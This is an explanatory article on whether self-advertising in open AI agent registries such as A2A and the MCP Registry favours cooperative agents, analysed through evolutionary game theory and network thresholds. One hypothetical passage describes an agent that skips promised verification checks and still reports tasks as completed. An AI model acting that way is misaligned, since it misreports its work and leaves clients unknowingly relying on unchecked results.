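# Does self-advertisement in open agent registries select for cooperative AI agents?

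## What is an open agent registry, and what would it mean for one to select for cooperation?

An agent registry is a directory in which people list AI agents and tools so that other agents can find and call them. An AI agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop. The model plans a step, the program carries it out with an outside tool or service, and the result goes back to the model. One of these steps can be searching a directory. *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent that lacks the tools for a task searches a source of listings and adds what it finds to its working set.

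A registry is open if anyone may list an agent in it. Many directories are closed. For example, Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, one of five designs compared in *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025), is a managed company directory with its own access policies. Jimenez and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, "free-form search", in which an agent looks for a partner across the whole Internet and nobody restricts who may offer one. The client and the agent it finds may then have no common owner, contract or past dealings, and the client has little besides the listing to go on.

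Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread or die out in a population depending on how much they benefit the agents that adopt them. One of its oldest problems is how helpful behaviour can survive among agents that would benefit from withholding help, and many of the answers depend on who is linked to whom. An open registry changes those links because agents can gain partners by describing themselves, and a good description may bring partners to helpful and exploitative agents alike.

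### One request, from card to result

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol by which one agent delegates work to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, explains it with roughly this case. A planning agent needs a driving route from Mountain View to San Francisco airport that avoids tolls, and tries to delegate the job to a specialist agent it has never dealt with before. Google published A2A in April 2025, and version 1.0 came out in March 2026. Since August 2026 the project has belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation.

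The vendor of the route agent first writes an agent card, the machine-readable description an agent publishes about itself. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the protocol's data formats, lists the fields every card must have, including a name, a description, a version, a list of addresses and a list of skills. Each skill needs a name, a description and keywords, and the vendor can add example requests. The vendor then puts the card at a fixed path on its own web domain, where any client that knows the domain can fetch it.

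Our planner does not know the domain, so it needs a registry. The vendor has registered the card with one, using that registry's own procedure because A2A does not define one. The planner queries the registry for the skill it wants and any technical requirements, and the registry returns matching cards or pointers to them.

The planner then has to choose an agent. Ghumare points out in the guide's second part that A2A gives skills no formal meaning beyond their names, keywords and examples, so matching a task to an agent depends on a language model's judgement or a hand-written routing table. Because a routing agent reads the skills when it decides where to send work, the card is an advertisement as well as a technical file, and Ghumare advises developers to treat the example requests as "closer to product copy than to documentation".

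After choosing an agent, the planner goes down the card's list of addresses and sends its request to the first one whose transport method it supports. The vendor's agent opens a task, whose state changes from "submitted" to "working". If the task succeeds, its state becomes "completed" and the agent returns the route. A2A's designers assumed that the vendor's agent is opaque, so the planner never sees its model, memory, tools or internal plan. The vendor's side also reports the task's state, so "completed" is the vendor's own claim.

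### Who writes the description, and who checks it

In A2A, the publisher writes the agent's card, and the protocol gives no one the job of checking whether the card describes the agent's skills truthfully. The publisher may sign the card, and a valid signature shows that no one has altered the text since. Ghumare stresses that the client must still decide whether it wants to give work to the organisation behind the key. Testing tools can find mistakes in a card's format. A2A also has no standard registry, so clients depend on catalogues built by other parties, whose owners decide how strict to be.

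The MCP Registry lists tools more than agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting a language model to outside tools and data through programs called MCP servers. The registry is its official central list of publicly accessible servers. It opened as a preview in September 2025 and remained in preview in mid-2026. Publishers supply the entries, which give a server's name, where to find it, how to run it and what it does. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the registry verifies that the publisher controls the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name, but leaves code scanning to the sites that host the code and the marketplaces that copy its listings.

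The maintainers do little policing beyond this. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* says consumers should assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that do not function, but they keep servers that are merely buggy, low-quality or insecure. Their definition of spam covers one kind of false advertising, a description full of marketing copy attached to an unrelated program. Users flag bad entries and the maintainers then take them down, according to the project's announcement of the preview (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

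AGNTCY's decentralised directory stores its records on many connected servers, and clients search them by skill, using terms from a shared classification with more than a hundred entries. In *Agent Directory Service*, the draft specification from Cisco, Muscariello and Polic (2026) give each record an identifier computed from its contents, so any change to the record produces a different identifier. Anyone can therefore confirm that a record is the one its publisher issued. This check doesn't show whether the agent is good at the skills its publisher lists, such as "sentiment analysis". Muscariello and Polic concede that capabilities are "often subjectively evaluated" and leave reputation systems to "emerge organically".

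*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, proposes adding three on-chain registries to A2A: one for identity, one for reputation and one for validation. Each agent in the identity registry is a token, and the token's owner controls the agent's registration file and can update it, according to Ethereum's *ERC-8004* text. Ethereum's official account promoted the standard as a way for AI services to "interoperate without gatekeepers", CryptoSlate reported. A contributor to the *ERC-8004* discussion thread pointed out early on that this openness meant someone could register an agent under a web domain that belongs to somebody else, and the draft at the time left it to users to compare the domain with the card. The reputation and validation registries give other parties somewhere to record what an agent has done, which neither the A2A card nor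 the MCP entry has a field for.

Bu, Guha and Smith (2026), in *ARD Specification*, propose adding a newer layer on top of these systems, a search service that covers MCP tools, A2A agents and other callable services together. Microsoft is developing it with Google, Nvidia, GitHub and others. They propose it because most language models now choose among tools by reading every description at once, which becomes impossible with thousands of tools. A search service could also rank candidates by signals other than their descriptions, such as the publisher's identity and patterns of use. If the proposal is widely adopted, an agent's chance of being chosen will depend on its ranking as well as its card.

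### The donation game

"Cooperation" needs a stricter meaning than it has in everyday talk, and the donation game supplies one. Two agents meet. Each may pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b, where b is greater than c. An agent that pays is a cooperator, and one that pays and gives nothing is not a possibility the game needs: a defector simply keeps its money and accepts whatever comes. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs to the agent named at the left of each row are these:

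| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 − 1 = 2 | −1 |
| **Agent defects** | 3 | 0 |

Two agents earn 2 each if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. But whatever its partner does, an agent earns 1 more by defecting.

The donation game fits a registry imperfectly in two ways. First, both players move in the game, whereas each delegation runs one way, from a client to a supplier. The game therefore describes agents that serve each other over a series of tasks better than it describes a single sale. Second, suppliers often charge. Work that a client pays for and can inspect is ordinary trade, so the cost c has to represent the part of the effort that the price does not secure, which is the care an agent could leave out and still be paid.

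That part can be large. Suppose an agent's card offers to compile lists of suppliers and check each one against an official company register. The checks cost the agent 1 in computing time and save the client 3 in avoided mistakes. The card describes the agent's skills accurately, and the agent can run the checks, but it skips them, sends a list in the usual format and reports the task as completed. The client notices nothing until one of the suppliers turns out not to exist, and may not realise even then that the checks were skipped. This agent is a capable defector. A less capable rival that runs every check but still misses some errors is a cooperator, yet a client who judged by a few sample results could easily prefer the defector.

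Agent cards describe the first of these qualities, capability. Google Cloud defines a skill as a behaviour "that the agent is likely to succeed at", but an agent's success when it tries does not show whether it will try when doing so takes a lot of effort and nobody is looking. A search by skill returns both careful agents and capable defectors. The MCP Registry's moderators would not remove a defector either, since its program performs the described task, though carelessly. Better matching of skills to tasks will thus raise the share of cooperators only if capable agents also tend to be cooperative, which is a separate factual question.

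### Networks, degree and update rules

In a large population where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, a cooperator earns 3x − 1 on average and a defector earns 3x, where x is the share of cooperators. At x = 0.9, for example, a cooperator earns 1.7 and a defector earns 2.7. The defector earns 1 more at every value of x, so defection spreads wherever members imitate those who earn more. It does so even though the population's average payoff, 2x, falls from 2 to 0 as cooperators disappear.

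In a network, each agent plays the game only with the agents it is linked to, rather than with everybody. An agent's degree, k, is its number of partners, and a cooperator bears the cost once for each partner. Suppose every agent has four partners. A cooperator with three cooperating partners earns 3 × 3 − 4 × 1 = 5, while a defector with only one cooperating partner earns 3. The cooperator does better because more of its partners cooperate. Theorists call this network reciprocity. It depends on cooperators being clustered together, since a defector with the same three cooperating partners would earn 9.

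In a registry, a link would connect two agents that regularly pass work to each other. An agent's degree is then its number of working partners, which may be far smaller than the number of listings it could search.

Payoffs change behaviour only if someone or something responds to them, and the update rule specifies how. Under one family of rules, an agent copies a neighbour that is doing well, while under another it ignores its neighbours and repeats whatever has brought it high payoffs. Both have plausible counterparts among registered agents. An operator may see a competitor earning more and copy its configuration, and an agent that learns by trial and error may find that skipped checks go unpunished and skip more of them. The registry influences which partners each agent gets, but any selection for or against cooperation happens through operators who keep, copy or retire agents and through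 learning inside the agents.

### Three things "selects for cooperation" can mean

One test of whether selection favours cooperation starts with a single cooperator in a population of N agents that otherwise all defect. If strategy made no difference to payoffs, agents would still copy one another at random until one agent's strategy had replaced all the others. Each agent's strategy would be equally likely to take over, so the cooperator's would do so with probability 1/N. Selection favours cooperation by this test if the actual probability is higher than 1/N. Cooperation can pass and still usually die out. In a population of 100, the threshold is 1 per cent, so cooperation would pass if it took over 2 per cent of the time and died out the other 98 per cent.

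A different test starts with a population in which cooperation is already common. Cooperation is stable if a few defectors who appear in that population do worse than the cooperators and dwindle. This test would matter to someone who runs a registry whose agents mostly cooperate and wants to know whether cooperation can survive the arrival of a few exploiters.

In the remaining sense, a registry selects for cooperation if we should expect the share of cooperators to rise from its current level. Whether this holds is probably the most useful thing to know about an actual registry, but it is also the hardest to settle from theory alone, because the answer can change with the starting share.

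These tests can disagree, so anyone who says that a registry favours cooperators has to specify in which sense and from what starting share of cooperators. Suppose cooperators prosper only when they make up at least 40 per cent of the population. Full cooperation is stable, but a registry that starts with 10 per cent cooperators will lose them. Or suppose cooperators do well when they are rare and badly when they are common, with the balance at 30 per cent. Their share would rise from 5 per cent and fall from 60, and defectors could invade a population of only cooperators. In the donation game, cooperation fails all three tests when everybody meets everybody.

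### The two claims

Evolutionary game theorists have derived a threshold for cooperation on fixed networks. Under one particular update rule, cooperation spreads only if b/c > k, where b is the benefit of an act of help, c is its cost, and k is the number of partners each agent has. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation can spread only if each agent has fewer than three partners.

The other claim is about networks whose links change quickly, as agents lose partners and find new ones through advertising. Let R_C be the advertising intensity of cooperators, meaning how strongly a cooperator promotes itself when someone is looking for a partner, and let R_D be the same for defectors. Cooperation then spreads only if cooperators advertise more than defectors, and by enough that

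b/c > R_C/(R_C − R_D).

The condition no longer includes the number of partners. With b = 3 and c = 1, it reduces to R_D < ⅔ R_C, so cooperators would have to advertise more than 1.5 times as strongly as defectors.

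## Where does the rule that benefit over cost must exceed the number of neighbours come from?

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues derived the rule, b/c > k, in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (2006), for a population whose links never change. Nowak and May had shown in the early 1990s that cooperators on a grid can survive by clustering. The 2006 paper added a formula for how large the benefit has to be.

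### Competition for a vacant site

In the model, N agents occupy a network and each has exactly k neighbours. A cooperator with i cooperating neighbours earns bi − ck, and a defector with j cooperating neighbours earns bj. An agent's fitness is 1 − w + w × payoff, where w is the strength of selection. The derivation assumes weak selection, meaning w is close to zero, so the game is one small influence among many on how well an agent does. This assumption is plausible for an AI agent whose success also depends on its price, speed and owner's marketing.

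Strategies spread by death-birth updating. At each step, a random agent dies and a copy of one of its neighbours takes its place. Each neighbour's chance of being copied is proportional to its fitness. The same process can describe imitation. At a random moment, an agent drops its strategy and adopts a neighbour's, slightly favouring neighbours with higher payoffs and ignoring its own payoff.

A ring, where k = 2, is the easiest case. The descendants of a single cooperator always form one unbroken arc, so cooperation spreads if the ends of the arc tend to advance. Suppose the defector just beyond one end dies. The last cooperator in the arc, on one side of the gap, receives b from the cooperator behind it and loses c for helping each of its two neighbours, so it earns b − 2c. The defector on the other side has another defector behind it and earns nothing. If the last cooperator dies instead,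 the rivals are the next cooperator in and the first defector. The dead agent had given b to both, so that cancels out and the comparison is again b − 2c against 0. The arc therefore tends to grow if b/c > 2.

On networks with more links, clusters of cooperators break into pieces of every shape, and a direct calculation was out of reach. Ohtsuki and colleagues therefore used pair approximation, which tracks how often two neighbours share a strategy and ignores larger patterns. Let q_C be the chance that a given neighbour of a cooperator is a cooperator, and q_D the chance that a given neighbour of a defector is one. Now put a cooperator and a defector beside the same vacant site. Each has k − 1 other neighbours, and whatever the site's last occupant gave them was the same for both. Without that common part, their payoffs are:

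- cooperator: b(k − 1)q_C − ck
- defector: b(k − 1)q_D

The comparison turns on how many more cooperating neighbours the cooperator has, which is (k − 1)(q_C − q_D). This number is one, whatever the value of k. The reason lies in how copying creates and destroys links between cooperators. When a defector dies and a cooperator's copy takes its place, the newcomer has one neighbour that certainly cooperates, namely the one it is a copy of. Each of its other k − 1 neighbours cooperates with chance q_D, since they were a defector's neighbours until then. The change creates 1 + (k − 1)q_D links between cooperators. In the opposite change, a defector's copy replaces a cooperator. One neighbour certainly defects, and the change destroys (k − 1)q_C links between cooperators. Under weak selection both changes happen almost equally often, so the clustering soon settles at the point where gains equal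 losses:

1 + (k − 1)q_D = (k − 1)q_C.

So the cooperator gains b from having one more cooperating neighbour than the defector, and loses ck by helping all k of its neighbours. Its payoff exceeds the defector's by b − ck, which is positive if b/c > k.

This also explains why extra neighbours hurt cooperators. Clustering gives a cooperator one extra helper whether it has three neighbours or twenty, but the total cost of helping grows with each neighbour. The table shows the effect when 10 per cent of the population cooperates, b = 5 and c = 1.

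| k | Cooperators among a cooperator's neighbours (q_C) | Cooperators among a defector's neighbours (q_D) | Cooperator's advantage, b − ck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 5% | 2 |
| 4 | 40% | 6.7% | 1 |
| 20 | 14.7% | 9.5% | −15 |

Cooperators and defectors live in very different neighbourhoods when each individual has three neighbours, but in nearly the same ones when each has twenty. Ohtsuki and colleagues compare their result with Hamilton's rule in biology, which says that altruism towards relatives can spread if b/c exceeds 1/r, where r is the degree of relatedness. In the network model, r corresponds to 1/k, where k is the number of neighbours.

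Pair approximation also shows that, in the donation game, the expected change in the cooperators' share, x, is proportional to x(1 − x)(b − ck). The sign does not depend on x, so if b/c > k, the share tends to rise from any starting level, a lone cooperator takes over more often than it would by chance, and a few defectors among cooperators tend to dwindle. The different tests of whether selection favours cooperation therefore give the same result here, though they can conflict in other games.

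### Other update rules

The threshold depends heavily on how agents change strategy. Ohtsuki and colleagues analysed three rules for changing strategy on the same networks, and the same method also works for a fourth, pairwise comparison, which is common in simulations.

| Update rule | What happens at each step | Selection favours cooperation if |
|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | A random agent dies and its neighbours compete for the site | b/c > k |
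| Imitation | A random agent keeps its own strategy or copies a neighbour's, with chances proportional to fitness | b/c > k + 2 |
| Birth-death | An agent reproduces, with a chance proportional to fitness, and its copy replaces a random neighbour | never |
| Pairwise comparison | A random agent compares its payoff with that of one random neighbour and may copy it | never |

Under imitation, an agent's own payoff also affects whether it switches strategy. A defector beside a cluster of cooperators earns more than the cooperators at the edge, so it is slower to switch than they are. With k = 4, the threshold rises from 4 to 6.

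Mathematically, imitation is death-birth updating in which each agent is also its own neighbour when it chooses whom to copy. Extending this self-link to the game itself has the opposite effect, making cooperation easier to sustain, because a cooperator collects part of the benefit of its own help. In *Evolutionary Dynamics with Self-Interaction Learning in Networked Systems*, Zeng, Feng and Szolnoki (2025) let agents play the donation game with themselves as well as their neighbours. For a large network with k = 4 and self-links as strong as the others, their formula gives a threshold of 3.

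Under birth-death updating, no ratio of benefit to cost is high enough to favour cooperation. One strategy can replace the other only where a cooperator and a defector are neighbours, and the outcome depends on which of the two reproduces. The cooperator still has one more cooperator among its k − 1 other neighbours than the defector has. But the defector also receives b from the cooperator beside it, while the cooperator receives nothing from the defector. The two therefore receive equal help, but only the cooperator bears the cost of helping, so its payoff is lower by ck however large b is.

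The same subtraction applies to pairwise comparison. In the version described by Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2014) in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*, a random agent copies a random neighbour with a probability that depends on the fitness of both. Copying changes the population only when one of the two is a cooperator and the other a defector, and the cooperator is again behind by ck. Under weak selection, cooperation is therefore not favoured, however large the benefit.

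Operators in an agent registry could plausibly follow either kind of rule. An operator who periodically scraps an agent and replaces it with a copy of one of its successful partners follows something like death-birth updating. An operator who first checks whether a particular partner earns more than their own agent before copying it follows something like pairwise comparison. Under pairwise comparison, on a fixed network with weak selection, no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation.

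### Small populations

The rule b/c > k needs a population much larger than k. For a regular network of any size, meaning one where all agents have the same degree, the condition under death-birth updating and weak selection is

b/c > (N − 2)/(N/k − 2),

as long as the right-hand side is positive. With 100 agents and k = 4, it is 98/23, or about 4.3, so the simple rule is nearly right. With 100 agents and k = 20, it is 98/3, or about 32.7. In a population of 10,000, the threshold for k = 20 falls back to 20.1. Once each agent has links to half the population, no benefit suffices. When N is below 2k, as Zeng and colleagues note, selection favours spite, which means paying a cost to harm others.

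Ohtsuki and colleagues saw the gap in their simulations. For each setting, they did a million runs, each starting with one cooperator in a random position and ending when one strategy had taken over. In populations of 100, b/c had to exceed k by a margin before cooperators took over more often than they would by chance. The margin was smaller in populations of 500.

Exceeding the threshold may help cooperation only slightly. With 100 agents, k = 4, b = 5, c = 1 and w = 0.001, a lone cooperator's chance of taking over is about 1.03 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if strategy made no difference. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) cautions against ranking networks by critical ratio alone, because the ratio marks where selection starts to help cooperation but does not measure how much it helps.

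### A formula for any network

In real networks, nodes seldom all have the same number of neighbours. In *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016) used random walks to find the exact condition under which weak selection favours cooperation on any connected network with two-way links.

Each agent copied its strategy from a neighbour, which had copied it from one of its own neighbours, and so on, so a strategy's ancestry traced back in time is a random walk along the links. Two agents' strategies have a common origin where their walks meet. Let t_n be the expected time until two walkers meet when they start at the two ends of a random n-step path through the network. Allen and colleagues prove that, when payoffs have no influence, t_n is also the expected time for which the agents at the two ends hold different strategies. Agents with a long meeting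 time therefore seldom match.

Cooperation is favoured if

b(t_3 − t_1) > c t_2.

A cooperator's rivals are the agents two steps away, because they share a neighbour with it and compete for that neighbour's site when it falls vacant. The right-hand side is the cooperator's extra cost. The cooperator always incurs c, while a rival incurs it only when it also cooperates, and t_2 is the time for which the two differ. The left-hand side is the cooperator's extra benefit. The cooperator receives help from agents one step away, which match it more often than the rival's neighbours, three steps away, and t_3 − t_1 is the difference.

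*Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks* (2022) lists t_1 = N − 1, t_2 = N − 2 and t_3 = N + N/k − 3 for a regular network. Dividing t_2 by t_3 − t_1 gives the formula for small populations above, which approaches k as N grows. The formula depends only on N and k, so it holds even where an agent's partners are partners of one another, a case that pair approximation leaves out. The same values confirm the result for pairwise comparison, where the rival is one step away instead of two and the condition becomes b(t_2 − t_1) > c t_1. Since t_2 − t_1 is −1, no positive b and c can satisfy it.

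The number of neighbours, k, enters through the term N/k. The factor 1/k is the chance that a random walk returns to its starting point on the second step, or equivalently that a neighbour picked by an agent picks that agent in return. Allen and colleagues conclude that cooperation does best where strong ties between pairs make such choices mutual.

Under their formula for links of unequal strength, the threshold can be far lower than the number of partners. Suppose each agent in a large population has 20 partners. If all links are equally strong, the threshold is 20. If one link is 19 times as strong as each of the others, so that half of an agent's dealings are with a single partner, the threshold drops to 3.8. An agent with one main partner and many occasional ones may therefore face a low threshold, provided that it also copies its main partner more often than the rest.

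In a star, by contrast, one hub is linked to many agents that have no other partners, as when a planning agent buys from specialists that deal only with it. A random walk on a star alternates between the hub and the outer agents, so three steps are equivalent to one. Then t_3 = t_1, and no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation. Joining two large stars by a link between their hubs lowers the threshold for benefit over cost to 2.5.

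The derivation of b/c > k assumes that agents copy the same neighbours they help. Allen and colleagues also give a version with one network for helping and another for copying. In that version, the extra benefit to a cooperator depends on whether its partners are more likely to share its strategy than its rivals' partners are. If the two networks are unrelated, this difference nearly disappears, and cooperation loses its advantage. A registry could easily separate the two networks, because the operator of a translation agent, for example, is more likely to study other translation agents than to study the clients that send it work.

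The formula is exact only under weak selection, but it can still be accurate when selection is somewhat stronger. In simulations on four kinds of network with 100 agents each, it accurately predicted the critical benefit-to-cost ratio when cooperating reduced an agent's fitness by 2.5 per cent.

### Why "average degree" is misleading

Ohtsuki and colleagues stated their rule using the average number of neighbours, and many later accounts repeat this. The average is k on a regular network, where every agent has k neighbours. But in the model they used, agents add up the payoffs from all their links, which makes the average the wrong number for uneven networks.

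In *A Condition for Cooperation in a Game on Complex Networks*, Konno (2010) redid the derivation for agents with unequal degrees. He found that b/c has to exceed the mean degree of an agent's neighbours, which is larger than the mean degree of agents. The neighbours of a vacant site compete to fill it, so agents with many links compete more often. These agents also incur the cost c for many acts of help.

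Take a network in which 90 of every 100 agents have degree 4 and the other 10 have degree 40, with no tendency for hubs to prefer or avoid each other. The mean degree is (90 × 4 + 10 × 40)/100 = 7.6. Each 100 agents have 760 link ends between them, and 400 of these belong to hubs. A random neighbour is thus a hub with a probability of 53 per cent, and the mean degree of neighbours is (360 × 4 + 400 × 40)/760, or about 22.9. With b/c = 10, cooperation passes the supposed threshold of 7.6 easily and falls far short of Konno's. (The network has to be much larger than 100 agents. Each hub should have about 21 other hubs among its neighbours, and in a population of 100 there would be only nine.)

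The mean degree is the right threshold if agents average their payoffs over their links instead of adding them up. Beside a vacant site, a cooperator with k neighbours is ahead of a defector with k neighbours by b − ck if payoffs are added, and by b/k − c if they are averaged. With added payoffs, the mean advantage over all neighbours is b − 22.9c, so cooperation needs b/c > 22.9. With averaged payoffs, the mean of 1/k over neighbours is 1/7.6, so cooperation needs only b/c > 7.6. *Evolution of Cooperation on Stochastic Block Models* (Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues, 2018) uses random walks to approximate the threshold for averaged payoffs, and its formula also gives about 7.6 for 10,000 agents with these degrees. The threshold triples if operators judge agents by total earnings rather than by earnings per partner.

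Both figures are approximations. Konno checked his condition on random networks and on scale-free networks, in which most agents have few links and a few hubs have many. But his scale-free networks were much less uneven than typical ones, so the figure of 22.9 for a network with such large hubs rests mainly on the theory. Allen and colleagues computed the exact critical ratio, with averaged payoffs, for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 agents. In 29 per cent of them, selection could not favour cooperation however large the benefit. In the rest, the critical ratio always exceeded the mean degree. The mean degree of neighbours was a reasonable guide to the critical ratio for many of these networks, but with wide scatter.

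Networks with identical lists of degrees can have different thresholds, so no formula based only on degrees can be exact. Allen and colleagues found examples with only six agents. They also constructed a network of many large stars, with every hub joined to every other hub. Its threshold is 1.5, below its mean degree of about 2.

### When hubs help cooperation

In 2005 Santos and Pacheco reported that scale-free networks make cooperation much easier to sustain. Konno's result, by contrast, implies that cooperation is never favoured in an infinitely large scale-free network of the typical kind, because the mean degree of neighbours is infinite. The two findings come from different models, so both can be right.

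*Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks* (Szolnoki, Perc and Danku, 2007) describes how hubs help cooperation. Half the agents, chosen at random, start as cooperators. An agent compares its total payoff with that of one random neighbour and copies the neighbour's strategy only if the neighbour earns more. Hubs have high totals because they have many links, so the agents around them soon copy them, whichever strategy they follow. A cooperating hub then earns a lot from the cooperators around it, while a defecting hub earns nothing from the neighbours it has turned into defectors. When two such hubs eventually compare payoffs, the cooperating hub has the higher one, so the defecting hub switches to cooperation and its followers soon do the same.

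In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a cooperating hub with 40 cooperating partners earns 80, while a defecting hub with 40 defecting partners earns 0. No agent with four partners can earn more than 12.

The strength of selection explains much of the disagreement with Konno. When selection is weak, agents copy worse-off neighbours almost as often as better-off ones, so a hub cannot gather followers. A cooperating hub then has on average about one more cooperating neighbour than a defecting hub, yet performs 40 acts of help. When selection is strong, the cooperating hub gathers followers, and its lead can grow from one cooperating neighbour to 40. The simulations used a form of pairwise comparison, under which no ratio of benefit to cost is high enough to favour cooperation when selection is weak, so the cooperation in them must come from strong selection.

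It also matters whether agents count their total payoff or their average payoff per link. Szolnoki and colleagues moved step by step from the first to the second on uneven networks with a mean degree of 4. In their game, mutual cooperation gave each player 1, and the only parameter was the payoff for exploiting a cooperator, which ranged from 1 to 2. Cooperators dominated over that whole range with total payoffs, but with payoffs per link they practically died out once the parameter exceeded 1.2, much as they do on regular networks. Maciejewski and colleagues likewise found that averaging can remove the advantage of uneven networks. Averaging has no such effect on regular networks, where every agent has the same number of neighbours, k, because dividing every payoff by k only weakens selection.

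So adding up payoffs helps cooperation when selection is strong and hinders it when selection is weak. A cooperating hub's large total payoff can lead its neighbours to cooperate too, but only if they respond to that payoff.

The payoff table also favoured hubs. In the game that Szolnoki and colleagues used, a cooperator that meets a defector earns 0, the same as two defectors earn. In the donation game it loses c. A cooperating hub surrounded by 40 defectors would therefore earn 0 in the first game and lose 40c in the second. The two tables differ by more than scale. *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* (2009) points out that adding a constant to every entry in the table can change the outcome when agents add up their payoffs, because an agent with 40 links receives the constant 40 times.

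Later work has found the hub effect to be fragile. In *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks* (2026), agents sometimes conform to those around them instead of copying whoever earns more. A high payoff then gives hubs much less protection against adopting the strategy of poorly connected neighbours, and cooperation generally declines. With death-birth updating and weak selection, Konno's ordering still holds. In *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared regular, small-world (regular with some links rerouted at random) and scale-free networks with a mean degree of about 4, and the scale-free ones needed the highest ratio of benefit to cost. In their model, an agent's fitness can also rise with its neighbours' payoffs. A single agent of this kind lowers the threshold by an amount roughly proportional to its number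 of links, so the effect is largest when the agent is a hub.

### What the rule assumes

The static threshold, in its simple form b/c > k, needs all of the following.

- The links stay the same while strategies change. Agents that gain or lose partners through advertising break this assumption.
- Every agent has the same number of partners, and all links are equally strong.
- The population is much larger than k.
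- Selection is weak.
- Agents change strategy by death-birth updating. They do not weigh their own payoff before copying, and they do not learn from it by trial and error, as many people and machines do.
- Agents copy the same partners that they help.
- Each act of help costs c and gives b, whoever the two agents are.
- A cooperator helps every partner, whatever the partner has done before, and a defector helps none. Nobody reciprocates, keeps records or refuses to deal with a known defector.

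## What happens to the threshold when advertising creates the links?

The rule b/c > k assumes that links never change, so it poorly describes agents that find partners by searching a directory. *Evolution of cooperation driven by active information spreading* (Wu, Park and colleagues, 2019) studies a population in which links break all the time and agents replace them by responding to one another's advertising, or "self-recommendation".

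### How agents gain and lose partners

Each agent has k partners on average, plays the donation game with all of them, and adds up the payoffs. At most steps, a random link breaks, regardless of how its two agents have behaved. One of the two, chosen with equal probability, looks for a replacement, and the other is left with one fewer partner. The chance that the searcher picks a given agent is proportional to that agent's advertising intensity, which is R_C for a cooperator and R_D for a defector. The total number of links stays the same, but the agents that advertise most accumulate more of them.

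With probability p, the searcher ignores advertising and picks a partner at random. This p is the searcher's stubbornness.

Occasionally, an agent compares its total payoff with a neighbour's. The further ahead the neighbour is, the more likely the agent is to copy the neighbour's strategy. Each strategy has its own advertising intensity, so a defector that becomes a cooperator also begins to advertise at R_C. Advertising in this model attracts partners but gives them no information. A searcher does not know in advance whether a candidate will cooperate, and it does not try to find out.

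### Which links survive

Let x be the share of cooperators, and suppose for now that nobody is stubborn (p = 0). A searcher then finds a cooperator with probability

y = xR_C/(xR_C + (1 − x)R_D).

If half the population cooperates and cooperators advertise three times as strongly as defectors, y is 75 per cent.

Now follow one link as it breaks and re-forms. If it joins two cooperators, the searcher must be a cooperator, and the link becomes a mixed one when the searcher finds a defector, with probability 1 − y. A mixed link turns into a link between two cooperators only if the cooperator does the searching and finds another cooperator, with probability y/2. The same reasoning applies to links between defectors. Wu, Park and colleagues assume that links change much faster than strategies, so the three types of link settle at the shares where these flows balance:

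- (cooperator–cooperator share) × (1 − y) = (mixed share) × y/2
- (defector–defector share) × y = (mixed share) × (1 − y)/2

Since the shares add up to one, the solution is y² for links between cooperators, 2y(1 − y) for mixed links and (1 − y)² for links between defectors. With y at 75 per cent, these shares are about 56, 38 and 6 per cent.

These are the shares we would see if each end of a link were a cooperator with probability y, independently of the other end, so cooperators do not cluster. In the example, three quarters of partners cooperate, for cooperators and defectors alike. The network reciprocity that the static threshold depends on is gone, and cooperators gain only more partners from advertising.

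### From links to payoffs

Cooperators are a share x of the agents and hold a share y of the link ends, so a cooperator has ky/x partners on average and a defector has k(1 − y)/(1 − x). The two numbers are in the ratio R_C to R_D. Each partner gives an agent by on average and costs a cooperator c, so the average payoffs are:

- cooperator: (ky/x)(by − c)
- defector: (k(1 − y)/(1 − x))by

The table gives the results for k = 20, b = 3, c = 1, R_C = 3 and R_D = 1.

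| Share of cooperators (x) | Partners per cooperator | Partners per defector | Partners that cooperate (y) | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 16.7 | 25% | −12.5 | 12.5 |
| 25% | 40 | 13.3 | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| 50% | 30 | 10 | 75% | 37.5 | 22.5 |
| 90% | 21.4 | 7.1 | 96% | 40.6 | 20.7 |

When cooperators are rare, attracting more partners hurts them. A link benefits a cooperator only if *by* exceeds *c*, which here requires more than a third of partners to cooperate. At 10 per cent cooperators, each additional link lowers a cooperator's expected payoff.

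Subtracting one payoff from the other gives

k[by(R_C − R_D) − cR_C] / (xR_C + (1 − x)R_D).

Cooperators are ahead if y > (c/b) × R_C/(R_C − R_D). But y is a probability and cannot exceed one. If the right-hand side is one or more, defectors earn more at every possible share of cooperators. Cooperation therefore has a chance only if c/b < 1 − R_D/R_C, which is the advertising threshold:

b/c > R_C/(R_C − R_D).

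A shorter argument leads to the same condition. A single defector among cooperators earns b from each partner, while a cooperator earns b − c. But the defector has only R_D/R_C times as many partners, so it does worse overall if bR_D/R_C < b − c, which rearranges to the threshold.

### How strongly defectors can advertise

In the next table, b = 3, c = 1, R_C = 3 and k = 20 stay fixed while the defectors' advertising increases. A cooperator linked only to cooperators always earns 20 × (3 − 1) = 40.

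| R_D | Threshold for b/c | Partners of a lone defector | Its payoff | Share above which cooperators gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 6.7 | 20 | 25% |
| 2 | 3 | 13.3 | 40 | none |
| 2.7 | 10 | 18 | 54 | none |
| 3 | no value suffices | 20 | 60 | none |

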